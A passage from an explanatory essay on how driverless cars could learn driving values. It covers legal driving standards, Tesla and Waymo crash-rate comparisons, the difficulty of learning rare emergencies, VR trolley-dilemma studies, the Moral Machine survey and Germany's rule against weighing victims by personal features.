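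Musk defended the rolling stop by saying that the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued only if the view was clear. Crossing slowly does no harm if nobody is there, but a full stop gives the driver more time to look, which helps protect people the driver has failed to notice. The rolling-stop function relied on the car detecting every relevant pedestrian and cyclist, and detectors miss some people, particularly children. The passenger gained a second or two, while anyone the car had missed bore the risk. Crossing the centre line to pass a double-parked vehicle is different because the driver can wait until the other side is clear, and obeying the line would block the road.

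The law sometimes requires drivers to do something that looks like a violation. For example, they have to obey a police officer who waves traffic through a red light at the scene of a crash. Waymo uses models that combine images with language to interpret such hand signals. A simple filter that deleted every recording of a car passing a red light would also delete these lawful examples.

### The careful and competent driver

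British law sets a standard between average driving and perfect obedience to traffic rules. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, a person drives carelessly if their driving falls below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver, and dangerously if it falls far below. Because the standard is based on what people may expect of a driver, it doesn't drop just because many drivers get worse. Following too closely is still careless even if most drivers do it.

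The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 applies this idea to driverless cars. Ministers must write safety principles aimed at making authorised cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and British roads safer overall than they would be without such cars. Under the Act, a car travels "legally" if its risk of committing a traffic offence is acceptably low. In June 2025 the Department for Transport began collecting evidence on what the principles should contain.

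Careful drivers can be much safer than the average driver. Suppose 90 of 100 drivers have one crash per million miles and the other ten, who drive drunk or exhausted, have 11. The average is then two. A driverless car with 1.5 crashes per million miles has 25% fewer crashes than the average driver but 50% more than the 90 careful ones. Replacing a drunk driver with this car would make the road much safer, but replacing a careful driver would make it more dangerous.

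UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, turns part of the standard into numbers. The system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable, and the regulation's guidance uses a model of a careful driver to decide which collisions are preventable. When another car cuts in, the model driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity. The system should avoid any collision that the model driver would avoid.

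The standard of a careful and competent driver works well for judging how a car responds when another vehicle cuts in, because engineers can measure reaction times and braking. They can less easily measure how much room such a driver leaves a cyclist or when the driver crosses a solid line. A developer could have driving examiners judge recordings of these situations and train a model on their answers. Asking labellers whether a careful and competent driver would have done the same is better than asking whether an Uber passenger would give five stars, because it covers everyone on the road. The examiners would still disagree in some cases, and someone would have to decide how to combine their answers.

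### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Crash rates can show whether a car has passed the human standard, but only if the comparison is fair. Tesla has claimed that FSD is "10x safer" than people. TechSpot, summarising a 2026 Reuters investigation, reports that Tesla counted crashes in its own cars only if an airbag inflated, then compared them with federal figures that include milder crashes. It also counted only crashes that happened while FSD was on or within five seconds of it switching off, whereas the federal window is 30 seconds. Tesla's cars are much newer than the average American car, and their owners often turn FSD off in difficult conditions. When researchers compared similar crashes, the gap narrowed significantly. In a June 2026 letter, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) called the company's statistics misleading and incomplete.

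Waymo's evidence is much stronger, because its cars drive without a person who can take over. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at the company published a peer-reviewed study comparing 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities and on similar kinds of road. Waymo's cars had about 80% fewer crashes with any injury, 85% fewer with a suspected serious injury, and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. Waymo's researchers chose the methods, but the company publishes data that outsiders can use to check the results.

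Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison between Waymo and human drivers. American drivers have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so at that rate there would be only two or three in Waymo's 200 million miles. That average also includes rural roads and highways, which differ from city streets.

The human figures in Kusano's study include drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so they measure average driving rather than careful and competent driving. Waymo made a closer comparison in 2022. It simulated real fatal crashes from around Chandler, Arizona, and compared its software with a model of a driver who is never impaired and always watches the road. When someone else had started the conflict, the model driver avoided 62.5% of the collisions and the software avoided 75%. There were few crashes, and Waymo built both the model and the simulations, so this is moderate evidence at best.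 The comparison also covers only emergencies, and much careful driving is slowing down early enough to avoid them.

Waymo's results show that a driverless car can crash less often than people do, but they don't show that copying people is the reason, because the company also trains with rewards and checks each path against written limits. Crash rates also don't measure some of what makes driving fair. Goddard and colleagues recorded cars passing and men waiting at the kerb, and a car that drove the way those drivers did could still have an excellent safety record.

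## Whether emergencies show what drivers value

Labellers can pick out good examples of ordinary driving because cars record so much of it, but they have almost no unavoidable-harm cases to choose from. Etzioni and Etzioni argued in 2017 that watching drivers could not teach a car what to do in such a crash, because these crashes are rare and drivers may react by reflex. Since then, fleets of cars with cameras have made rare events easier to record, and psychologists have tested how people steer in simulated emergencies.

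### How much driving a car would have to watch

In 2013, American drivers covered about 92 million miles for every death (1.09 deaths per 100 million miles). Someone who drives 13,500 miles a year for 60 years covers about 810,000 miles, so a car would have to follow drivers for about 113 lifetimes, on average, to record one death. Injuries occur about once every 1.6 lifetimes. Etzioni and Etzioni's estimate of "several lifetimes" is therefore reasonable for injuries but much too low for deaths.

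The rates have hardly changed. NHTSA estimated about 75 injuries per 100 million miles in 2023 and 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles in 2024. That is one death every 83 million miles, or about 103 lifetimes of driving.

A fleet can cover those distances quickly. At human rates, Waymo's 200 million miles would include about two deaths, but software was driving, so the recordings wouldn't show what a human driver would have done. A million camera-equipped cars with human drivers, each covering 13,500 miles a year, would record about 160 deaths and 10,000 injuries each year at the more recent rates.

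Few of those crashes would involve a choice between victims. A driver who falls asleep and hits a tree is not choosing whom to hurt, and neither is one who pulls out in front of an unseen motorcycle. If one death in 100 involved such a choice, the million cars would record one or two examples a year, far too few to learn from if each crash differs from the last. There would be nearly 400 a year across all American roads.

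### Why rare examples are hard to learn

Collecting more recordings may help less than expected. In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) analysed how a network learns a rare situation when most of its training data is routine driving. In many routine situations a driver could reasonably do several things, but a recording shows only what the driver did. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue that this ambiguity in common situations interferes with learning the rare ones.

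A network learns in small steps, adjusting its weights after each example. If a share p of the examples show a rare situation, that situation comes up about pT times in T steps. Each occurrence moves the relevant weights in the same direction, so the total effect on them grows in proportion to pT.

The routine examples disturb the same weights. Suppose half of all drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, and both are safe. Even if the network has already learned this, each recording pushes it slightly towards one side or the other. These pushes average out to zero but don't cancel exactly. Like someone who tosses a coin before every step to decide which way to go, the weights drift by a distance that grows with √T. In a problem with d dimensions, only about 1/√d of each push affects the weights that matter for the rare situation. This gives

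signal / noise ≈ pT / √(T/d) = p√(Td).

Learning is reliable only if this ratio is at least about 1, which requires T to be at least about 1/(dp²). A situation that is ten times as rare therefore takes 100 times as much training. If d is 100, a situation that makes up one in 1,000 examples takes about 10,000 steps to learn and appears ten times during training. A situation that makes up one in 10,000 examples takes about a million steps and has to appear 100 times.

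The amount of data needed depends on how much of driving consists of very rare situations. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume that the frequency of the r-th most common rare situation is proportional to 1/r^β. When β is 2, halving the overall error takes 16 times as much data. When β is 1.25, very rare situations make up a larger share, and halving the error takes about 1,000 times as much.

They derived this for a small network with one hidden layer and invented data, in which 90% of the examples were of a single ambiguous type. They suspect that larger networks would do worse but don't prove it. They also link the result to the "Chinchilla law" for language models, in which they say error falls as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent below 0.1. The 2022 paper behind that law put the exponent at about 0.28. Reducing error a hundredfold would take about 14 million times as much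 data at 0.28 and 10²⁰ times as much at 0.1. The two Mobileye executives accept that their analysis doesn't rule out end-to-end driving.

Engineers can partly remedy this by repeating rare recordings, much as NVIDIA included extra images of bends. Repetition raises p because p is the situation's share of the training data rather than its share of real driving. But engineers need enough different recordings, because showing a network the same two crashes 1,000 times mostly teaches it about those two crashes.

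The analysis may be too optimistic for ethical choices, since it assumes that every rare situation has one correct answer. Suppose that 60% of drivers swerve in an emergency and 40% don't. Their effects on the network's weights would mostly cancel, leaving a signal one-fifth as strong as if they all agreed. By the same formula, the network would need 25 times as much training just to learn which response was more common.

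### What simulators can supply

A simulator can produce as many emergencies as engineers want. When the aim is to avoid a crash, it can also show whether a response was right, because the program records whether two vehicles touched. This is one reason closed-loop simulation works well for collision avoidance. But the program can't determine whether hitting one pedestrian was better than hitting another.

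*TrolleyMod v1.0* criticises the Moral Machine for depicting crashes so simply that it might leave out details that matter to people's choices. The program it presents is more realistic, but the answers still come from the players, so a player who swerves the wrong way by mistake appears to have expressed a preference.

### Choosing a lane in virtual reality

Virtual reality experiments can measure how often such mistakes happen. In *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* (Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues, 2017), 105 people wore headsets and drove a virtual car along a suburban road. Obstacles emerged from fog in one or both lanes, and participants chose a lane with the arrow keys. They had four seconds to decide in one set of nine trials and one second in another. The 17 obstacles included objects, animals, people and groups.

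The researchers then tested whether a "value of life" for each obstacle could predict these choices. Leaving aside small adjustments for the lanes, their model uses the same formula as the reward model in the Ethical Decision Head, with an obstacle's value in place of a path's score. In the four-second trials, the boy's value was 2.76 and the man's was 2.12, so the model predicts that people will spare the boy 65.5% of the time. The team compared this model with a more detailed one and a simpler one, testing each on trials it had not been fitted to:

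| Model | Adjustable numbers | Accuracy with 4 seconds | Accuracy with 1 second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate number for each pair of obstacles | 155 | 89.3% | 78.8% |
| One value for each obstacle | 20 | 91.6% | 80.8% |
| One value for each of five categories | 7 | 91.2% | 80.5% |

An accuracy of nearly 92% overstates the evidence that drivers' choices reveal a scale of values, because many trials set a person against an animal or an object, and those choices are easy to predict. The model with five categories gave every single person the same value and did almost as well. The experiment therefore shows that people will hit a goat to spare a person, but it provides much less evidence about choices between people. For example, only five of the four-second trials set a man against a woman. The team also excluded three participants whose choices mostly contradicted the model, which probably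 raised its accuracy a little.

The trials with an empty lane tell us more about reflexes, because nobody had a reason to hit the obstacle. Participants still hit it 2.8% of the time when they had four seconds and 12.0% of the time when they had one. If these mistakes were equally common in the other trials and nothing else changed, the accuracy of the model with one value per obstacle would fall from 91.6% to about 83.5%. It fell to 80.8%, so mistakes could account for about three-quarters of the drop. The researchers could not tell whether people's moral judgements also became less clear under pressure. They considered one second more time than drivers have in most real emergencies, and their participants knew that an emergency was coming.

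The same research group later tested whether the time limit or the headset had distorted people's choices. In *How does the method change what we measure?*, Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019) gave 85 people similar dilemmas, either in virtual reality with about four seconds to answer or on an ordinary screen with no time limit. They found no clear difference in the choices, and most people using the ordinary screen still answered within about four seconds. In a second experiment, they gave 93 people only 1.2 to 1.6 seconds in some trials. In those trials, people's preference for sparing the young over the old was clearly weaker, although they didn't stay in their lane more often. Four seconds therefore seems to be enough time for people to act on a preference in a simple dilemma, but a second or so often isn't.

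### Choices between people

A larger experiment focused on choices between people. *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance* (Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues, 2018) and *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues, 2017) use data from the same 189 participants, so they count as one set of evidence. The virtual car travelled at 36 kilometres per hour, and participants could not brake but had four seconds to choose a lane.

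When one lane held a single adult and the other held two, four or six, participants spared the larger group about 95% of the time. About 90% spared a child rather than an adult, and 72% spared an adult rather than an elderly man. In another set of trials, participants could avoid a group only by driving onto the pavement and hitting one person there. About 85% did this to spare two people, and about 92% to spare three or more.

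The team also checked whether participants were responding to age or only to size. Given a choice between the child and a kneeling man of the same height, 79% spared the child. However, 62% spared the kneeling man over a standing one, perhaps because he seemed more likely to be badly hurt.

Participants could also sacrifice themselves by driving into a chasm instead of hitting a group. About 52% did so to spare two people, and roughly 70% did so to spare five or more. Bergmann and colleagues found that 39% of participants always sacrificed themselves, 20% never did, and 17% did so only once the group reached a certain size. The other 24% were not fully consistent. Faulhaber and colleagues calculated that changing only 5.2% of the choices would make every participant fit a rule with a personal threshold for group size. Random reflexes would be unlikely to produce such an orderly pattern.

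These figures for self-sacrifice are weak evidence of what drivers would do on a real mountain road. In the experiment, driving into the chasm led only to a black screen and the next trial, and Bergmann and colleagues acknowledge that participants had no real survival response. Some participants also told Faulhaber and colleagues that they drove into the group because they thought the slow car would injure people but not kill them, while the fall would kill the driver.

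Results elsewhere vary widely. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025) summarises one study of 40 people that reported an 82% rate of self-sacrifice, and another of 15 people in which nobody sacrificed themselves. The studies used different scenarios. If results depend so heavily on the set-up, a car could learn very different values from different simulators.

### When there is time to choose, there is usually time to stop

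Drivers who have four seconds to think can normally brake. In the experiment with 189 participants, people became visible 55 metres ahead of a car travelling at 10 metres per second. The careful driver modelled in UN Regulation 157, who begins braking after 1.15 seconds, would stop within about 18 metres by braking at 8 m/s², with 37 metres to spare. The researchers therefore had to remove the brake to create a dilemma.

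This applies well beyond the experiment. If the obstacle stands still and the warning lasts t seconds, the same driver can stop from any speed up to

v = 2 × 8 × (t − 1.15) metres per second.

With four seconds' warning, a driver can stop in time from up to about 164 kilometres per hour, and with two seconds, from up to about 49. With one second, the driver reaches the obstacle before starting to brake. A wet road, failed brakes or an oncoming vehicle would change these figures. But on a dry road with working brakes, a driver at town speeds who can't stop has usually had less than about two seconds' warning, and people are most likely to make mistakes when they have so little time.

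One study that Pucci and Gagliardi summarise tested 32 drivers under such conditions, with two seconds to act and poor visibility. When the choice was between one pedestrian and five, only 43% steered towards the one. When the choice was between five pedestrians and an empty path, only 62.5% took the empty path, so more than a third hit five people when they could have hit nobody. It is hard to think of values that would explain this. Eye tracking suggested a simpler reason, since the drivers glanced left and right less often during the critical moments. The sample was small, but the result strongly supports Etzioni and Etzioni's point about reflexes.

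In 1994 Lisa Adams of the University of Michigan reviewed studies of how drivers avoid obstacles and found that they tend to brake rather than steer, even where steering would work better. Suppose a driver brakes in a straight line and hits a child, although the car could have swerved into an empty parked van. An inverse reinforcement learning algorithm might infer that the driver cared more about the van than about the child, when the driver had only braked as most people do.

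As Sütfeld and colleagues note, people usually excuse a driver who makes a bad decision in a fraction of a second with incomplete information. They are less forgiving if the driver was speeding beforehand, because the driver had time to make that choice. How fast someone passes a row of parked cars is therefore better evidence of their values than which way they swerve when a child runs out. Recordings of ordinary driving also contain far more examples of drivers passing parked cars than of emergency swerves.

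### Imagined and real harm

Giving people more time reduces mistakes, but it doesn't make the harm real. In the footbridge dilemma, a person can stop a runaway trolley from killing five people by pushing a man in front of it. In a study of 40 people that Pucci and Gagliardi include, 20% endorsed pushing him in a written survey, but 70% pushed him in virtual reality. Driving dilemmas seem less sensitive to the method, since Sütfeld and colleagues got similar results with headsets and ordinary screens in 2019, though neither method puts anyone in danger.

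*Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (2018), by Dries Bostyn and two colleagues at Ghent University, describes an experiment in which participants believed the harm was real. Each participant faced two cages, one holding five mice and the other a single mouse. After 20 seconds, the five would receive a very painful but non-lethal electric shock, unless the participant pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mice were actually shocked. About 84% of these participants pressed the button, compared with 66% of people who only imagined the situation. The participants' answers to standard written dilemmas did not predict who would press it, though they did predict something about how people felt about the decision.

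Shocking a mouse is very different from running someone over, so the percentages can't be applied to driving. Participants had 20 seconds, so reflexes are unlikely to explain the gap. The experiment gives us reason to doubt that answers about imagined crashes predict what drivers would do in real ones.

That matters less if a car is meant to learn what people think is right. Someone can sincerely judge that drivers should protect a child and still freeze when a child appears. This is why Goodall wanted people to score recorded crashes without time pressure. But the mouse experiment counts a little against this approach too, because some people may not know what they think until they believe the harm is real.

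### A rule for crashes that may never happen

Some researchers think engineers should stop trying to solve these dilemmas. In *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* (2020), the psychologist Julian De Freitas and three colleagues argued that cars will hardly ever face one and would struggle to recognise it or act on it. To recognise a dilemma, a car would have to know who was in each path, what would happen to them and that no safe option remained. To act on it, the car would need enough control to choose whom to hit but not enough to avoid a collision. They thought it more useful to make cars better at avoiding harm in general.

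Recognising a dilemma is difficult because real ones are so rare, as a rough calculation shows. If one road death in 100 involves a choice between victims, such a death occurs about once every 8.3 billion miles. Software that wrongly detected a dilemma only once every 100 million miles would be remarkably good, but it would still raise about 83 false alarms for every real case. In some of them, a car programmed to hit one person instead of five might swerve into a real pedestrian to avoid five people it had detected by mistake.

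Etzioni and Etzioni similarly call it a "grievous error" to base thinking about the ethics of AI on such extreme cases. If they are right, a car's inability to learn from such cases is only a minor objection to bottom-up learning.

However, a car will do something in these cases whether or not engineers have planned for them, and even an instruction to always stay in lane determines in advance who gets hurt. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* points out that cars can't avoid every accident while they share roads with unpredictable people and animals, so someone has to program their responses beforehand. Sütfeld and colleagues add that a case too unlikely to worry one car's owner is likely to happen somewhere in a fleet of millions running the same software.

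Bergmann and colleagues make the same point about people who want a car simply to brake and stay in its lane. They describe a child stepping out from behind parked cars, too close for the car to stop, beside an empty pavement. A car that must stay in its lane would hit the child, even though swerving would harm nobody. If an adult were standing on the pavement, following the rule would protect the adult but not the child. Many people might accept this, because the adult was somewhere cars aren't supposed to go, but it is still a moral decision.

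De Freitas and his colleagues are right that a special program for detecting dilemmas could do more harm than good. A car still needs a general emergency rule, such as braking hard and leaving its lane only if the other path is clearly empty. To follow such a rule, the car has to detect free space, which it must do anyway, but it doesn't have to compare victims. Engineers can test the rule in thousands of simulated emergencies, and people can take as much time as they need to judge the results.

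## Whether many people's choices yield one set of values

Even with as many recordings as they wanted of drivers who had time to think, engineers would still have to work out what each driver valued and then combine the values of drivers who disagree.

### Why the same driving fits different values

A driver passes a cyclist with 80 centimetres to spare. He may be late for work and willing to put the cyclist in more danger to save time. He may want to leave a metre and a half but misjudge where the side of his car is. Or he may not care about the cyclist. The recording looks the same in all three cases, but a car that shared his values would drive differently in each. If he was late, it would leave more room on unhurried trips. If he misjudged the gap, it would always leave a metre and a half. If he was indifferent, it would leave whatever gap suited its passenger.

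Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this kind of doubt goes further than most people would expect. They describe a person in two parts. A reward function R gives a value to each action in each situation, and a planner p turns that reward into behaviour, complete with the person's mistakes and biases. An observer who knows the person's policy π looks for a pair that satisfies

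p(R) = π.

Every possible reward belongs to some pair that fits, because the planner could be one that produces π whatever the reward is. An observer can also take any pair that fits and reverse both parts. The reward −R treats everything good as bad, and the planner −p responds to any reward as p would respond to its opposite. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

A driver who wants to protect cyclists and usually succeeds therefore behaves exactly like one who wants to hit them and nearly always fails.

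Scientists often choose between explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and found that preferring simpler pairs doesn't help here. The reversed pair is about as simple as the original, since it adds little more than two minus signs. Some absurd explanations are among the simplest, such as that the driver has no goals and just carries out a fixed list of actions. A realistic explanation is probably longer because it has to include a lot of detail about human error, although they argue for this rather than prove it.

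More recordings would not solve the problem either. If a driver always acted optimally, an observer could rule out many rewards by watching the driver in enough different situations. But Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even if the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

They nevertheless call it "no reason for despair". People work out each other's aims every day and often agree about them, so they must share some assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Modest assumptions of this kind help a lot in explaining why a driver passes close to a cyclist. Suppose that the driver doesn't want to scrape his own car, and that he judges distances about as well beside a gatepost as beside a bicycle. If he keeps clipping gateposts, he probably misjudged the gap. If he never clips them, but leaves cyclists much more room on Sundays than on weekday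 mornings, haste is the better explanation. If he passes just as close on Sundays, he probably doesn't care much about cyclists. Other explanations are still possible, but few people would believe them.

Researchers have inferred people's goals together with specific errors, such as giving too much weight to the near future. More often, they assume that people usually choose the better option but make random slips. This assumption works badly for errors that always go the same way. If a driver underestimates the width of his car by the same amount every day, researchers who treat his errors as random will conclude that he likes to leave little room when he passes.

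Engineers can learn something about values from driving, but they first need a theory of human error. If that theory is wrong, more data will only make them more confident in the wrong values. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of the is-ought gap. Asking people directly avoids some of the difficulty, since engineers don't have to infer motives from how people steer. But a survey answer is also behaviour, and it can depend on how the researcher asks the question.

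### The car people approve of and the car they would buy

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015), an early version of the 2016 work that Etzioni and Etzioni cite, describes six online surveys of 182 to 451 people each. The researchers recruited US residents through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and paid them 25 cents each. Such workers do not necessarily represent the American public.

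In the first survey, 76% of respondents thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians, but in another survey only 23% approved of the sacrifice when it would save a single pedestrian. People still thought it more moral to sacrifice the passenger to save many pedestrians when they imagined being in the car themselves. Even when they imagined a family member beside them, they rated the sacrifice above the midpoint of the scale.

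They were much less willing to buy such a car. On a scale of 1 to 100, the median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice the respondent and a relative was 19, compared with 50 for a car that would protect them. In the fourth survey, people divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car, once by how moral each was, once by how comfortable they were with other people's cars using it, and once by how likely they were to buy a car that used it. Programming a car to kill its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but 33 for likelihood of buying.

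People can consistently want others to make a sacrifice that they would not volunteer for themselves. Many people support a tax but would not donate the same amount. However, supporters of a tax want it to be compulsory, and these respondents did not want the government to require self-sacrificing cars. Their median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without such a regulation and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that a regulation could therefore lead to more deaths if it delayed the spread of cars that are otherwise safer.

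An engineer building these people's values into a car would have to choose which answer to use. A model trained on their moral judgements would sacrifice the passenger, while an ethics bot based on their purchases would protect them. Asking more people the same questions would not settle which is right. The purchase figures are also weaker evidence than the moral judgements, because nobody could buy a driverless car in 2015 and the team expected opinions to change.

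### What the Moral Machine found

Surveys of a few hundred people cannot cover many features of a crash at once. The Moral Machine website, which supplied the data for the voting system described earlier, opened in June 2016 and eventually ran in ten languages. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed almost 40 million decisions by more than two million people in 233 countries and territories.

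The dilemmas varied nine factors. Of the 13 dilemmas in each session, one was entirely random, and two focused on each of these factors: species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status. The program also chose at random whether the car would have to swerve, whether one of the groups was in the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Because the factors varied independently, the team could isolate the effect of each. It took the probability that visitors spared one kind of character, such as the young, and subtracted the probability that they spared the other kind, averaging over the other factors. For age the difference was 0.49, so visitors choosing between young and old spared the young about three times in four.

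Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. They also tended to spare people who were crossing legally and people of higher status. They only weakly preferred to spare pedestrians over passengers and to let the car stay on course. Almost 493,000 visitors answered questions about themselves, and dividing them by age, gender, income, education, politics or religion did not reverse any of the nine preferences.

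Countries differed more. Awad and colleagues took the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and grouped those with similar answers. This produced a Western cluster of North America and much of Europe, an Eastern cluster that includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and a Southern cluster of Latin America and places with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Visitors from the Southern cluster also cared less about sparing humans over pets and more about sparing women.

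*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) takes scores for four countries from the project's website, which ranks 117 countries on each preference. The country with the weakest preference scores 0 and the country with the strongest scores 1, so Japan's 0.00 means that Japanese visitors had the weakest preference for sparing more people, not that they had no such preference.

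| Preference | United States | China | Japan | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparing more people | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Sparing the young | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Sparing higher status | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

People in two countries can share the same general preferences and still disagree about what a car should do, because they weigh those preferences differently. Suppose people in both countries prefer to spare more lives and to spare the young, but those in the first count an extra life as worth 3 points and youth as worth 2, while those in the second do the reverse. If a car must hit either one child or two elderly people, people in the first country would want it to spare the two elderly people, while those in the second would choose the child.

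The visitors to the website were a self-selected sample. Awad and colleagues acknowledge this and say that policymakers should not treat the data as conclusive evidence of public opinion. They are somewhat reassured that the answers correlate with other facts about each country. For example, visitors from countries with greater economic inequality treated people of high and low status more differently, and visitors from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally. These patterns make it unlikely that visitors were clicking at random, but they don't show that people who choose to play an online game about driverless cars think like others in their country.

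In a 2025 laboratory experiment, described in *Event-related potentials reveal incongruent behavior of autonomous vehicles*, Bertheau, Boetzel and Herrmann showed the original pictures to 34 people while recording their brain activity. They replicated most of the website's behavioural findings, which is some evidence that the results don't depend entirely on who visited the website. But participants had the same two options in each dilemma, so the experiment could not show whether they would have preferred a third.

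### When people can ask for equal treatment

Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray, psychologists at the University of North Carolina, thought the problem was offering only two options. Someone who believes a car should ignore gender can't say so when the only choices are to kill the man or to kill the woman. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), they asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, from samples chosen to resemble the two populations, about one factor at a time. About half had to choose a group to save. The others could also choose to treat both groups equally.

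When people had to choose between saving men and women, 87.7% saved women, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when it was an option. About 80% wanted children and elderly people treated equally, although preferences based on age had been among the strongest on the website. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more people rather than fewer.

The Moral Machine team replied that the wording had tilted the results. The first two options mentioned killing and the third did not, though the team pointed out that "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would describe the third just as accurately. Bigman and Gray had tried to rule this out in a second study, whose third option had the car decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions,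 but 92.6% still wanted the car to ignore gender and 84.7% wanted it to ignore status. On the question about the law, 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obeyed it.

The team also had its own unpublished data from sliders that visitors could adjust after their 13 decisions. There was one slider for each factor, with equal treatment at the midpoint. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, equality was the most common position for gender, fitness and social status, but not for age, species, number or crossing legally. Yet the same visitors had favoured high-status people in the dilemmas. The team suggests that these visitors had an implicit bias they would not want a car to act on.

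Each method has a weakness. The sliders started at an estimate of each visitor's preference based on earlier answers, which probably kept some people close to those answers. People may choose "treat equally" in a survey because it sounds respectable. Both methods indicate that most people don't want cars to consider gender, fitness or status, so the evidence for this is fairly strong. The methods give different results on age, and neither is clearly more reliable.

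Even people who agree on equal treatment may want different things from a car. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that people want impartiality, meaning that the victims' personal characteristics do not influence the decision. This rules out some reasons for a choice but does not settle what the car should do. Suppose a car is heading for a woman and could swerve into a man. Tossing a coin and always staying on course would both be impartial, but the coin gives each person an even chance of surviving, while staying on course kills the woman.

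Paulo and colleagues asked people about dilemmas involving age, status and gender, and described the impartial option as random choice, alternation or inaction. Impartiality was again the main preference, and inaction was the most popular way to carry it out. This suggests that Etzioni and Etzioni's proposal to choose victims at random doesn't reflect what the public wants. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* describes another survey with a compatible result, in which people wanted a car to stay in its lane and make an emergency stop by default, even if another action would do more good overall.

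Inaction can also kill more people than swerving would. In an example from Paulo and colleagues, a car is about to hit a mother and her child. Swerving left would kill only the child, and swerving right would kill only the mother. If the car stays on course, both die. A better impartial rule would be to save as many people as possible first, and then choose between the two swerves at random. People who pick inaction in a simple dilemma may not have thought about cases like this.

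### What averaging does to minorities

A car that follows the average preference turns a majority's view into a fixed rule. Visitors to the Moral Machine spared the older person about one time in four. In 100 crashes that each forced a choice between one young and one old person, their choices would have saved about 25 of the old people. A car that always took the option with the higher average score would save none of them, so the minority who wanted to protect the old would be overruled every time.

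Averages also leave out anyone the researchers did not ask about. The Moral Machine did not include race, religion or disability. Bigman and Gray ask readers to imagine that it had made people choose between Black and white pedestrians. The combined answers might well have revealed a racial bias, but few people would conclude that cars should share it. If a majority's racial bias is no reason to programme a car to share it, then using a majority's preference about age or status needs some justification other than the size of the majority.

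Some people had almost no say. Among the 130 countries in the clusters, the number of respondents ranged from 101 to 448,125. If every respondent counts equally, the country with the most respondents has more than 4,000 times the weight of the country with the fewest. Researchers could weight the answers by each country's population, but this would still leave out people without internet access and young children, who are among those most at risk from traffic.

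Researchers now use the average as a standard for judging machines. In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2025) judged 52 language models by how closely their answers matched human preferences. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* measures each model's distance from the average visitor on nine factors, including gender, fitness and social status. On that measure, a model that ignored status would score worse than an otherwise identical one that favoured the rich as much as the average visitor did. The slider results suggest that many of those visitors would prefer the model that ignored status.

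Developers could use a separate average for each region. This would respect some differences, but a national average can override a minority just as a global one can. Someone would also have to decide whether a car should change its rules at a border. Philosophers disagree about whether regional beliefs can justify regional rules. As *The Relativistic Car* explains, a relativist holds that an action can be right for members of a culture that approves of it and wrong for members of one that doesn't. A universalist thinks it must be right for both or wrong for both. The differences in belief found in the survey data are compatible with either view.

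### The German rule on personal features

In 2017, before the Moral Machine's results were published, an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry issued guidelines for automated driving that restricted which preferences could count. Rule 7 puts human life above animal life in unavoidable accidents, and the Moral Machine's visitors overwhelmingly agreed. Rule 9 prohibits any distinction between victims based on personal features, such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It does not rule out programming cars to reduce the number of people hurt.

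Awad and colleagues note that Rule 9 clashes with the strong preference for sparing the young. They warn of a backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child, though they don't conclude that governments must follow public opinion. Bigman and Gray's results suggest that the clash may be smaller than it looks, since most of their respondents, when given the option, wanted people treated equally, as the commission did.

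The rule would still apply if most people disagreed with it. Constitutions protect some rights so that majorities can't vote them away. In 2006 Germany's constitutional court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner, partly because the state may not treat innocent passengers as mere objects in order to save other people. Someone who accepts this reasoning will not want to use a survey to decide whose life a car should value more.

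In 2021 Germany put part of the guidelines into its law on autonomous driving. The law requires a car's accident-avoidance system to give human life the highest priority. If the car can't avoid endangering one person or another, the system must not weigh their lives by personal characteristics. The law doesn't specify whether a car should hit one person to avoid five, so manufacturers still have to decide.

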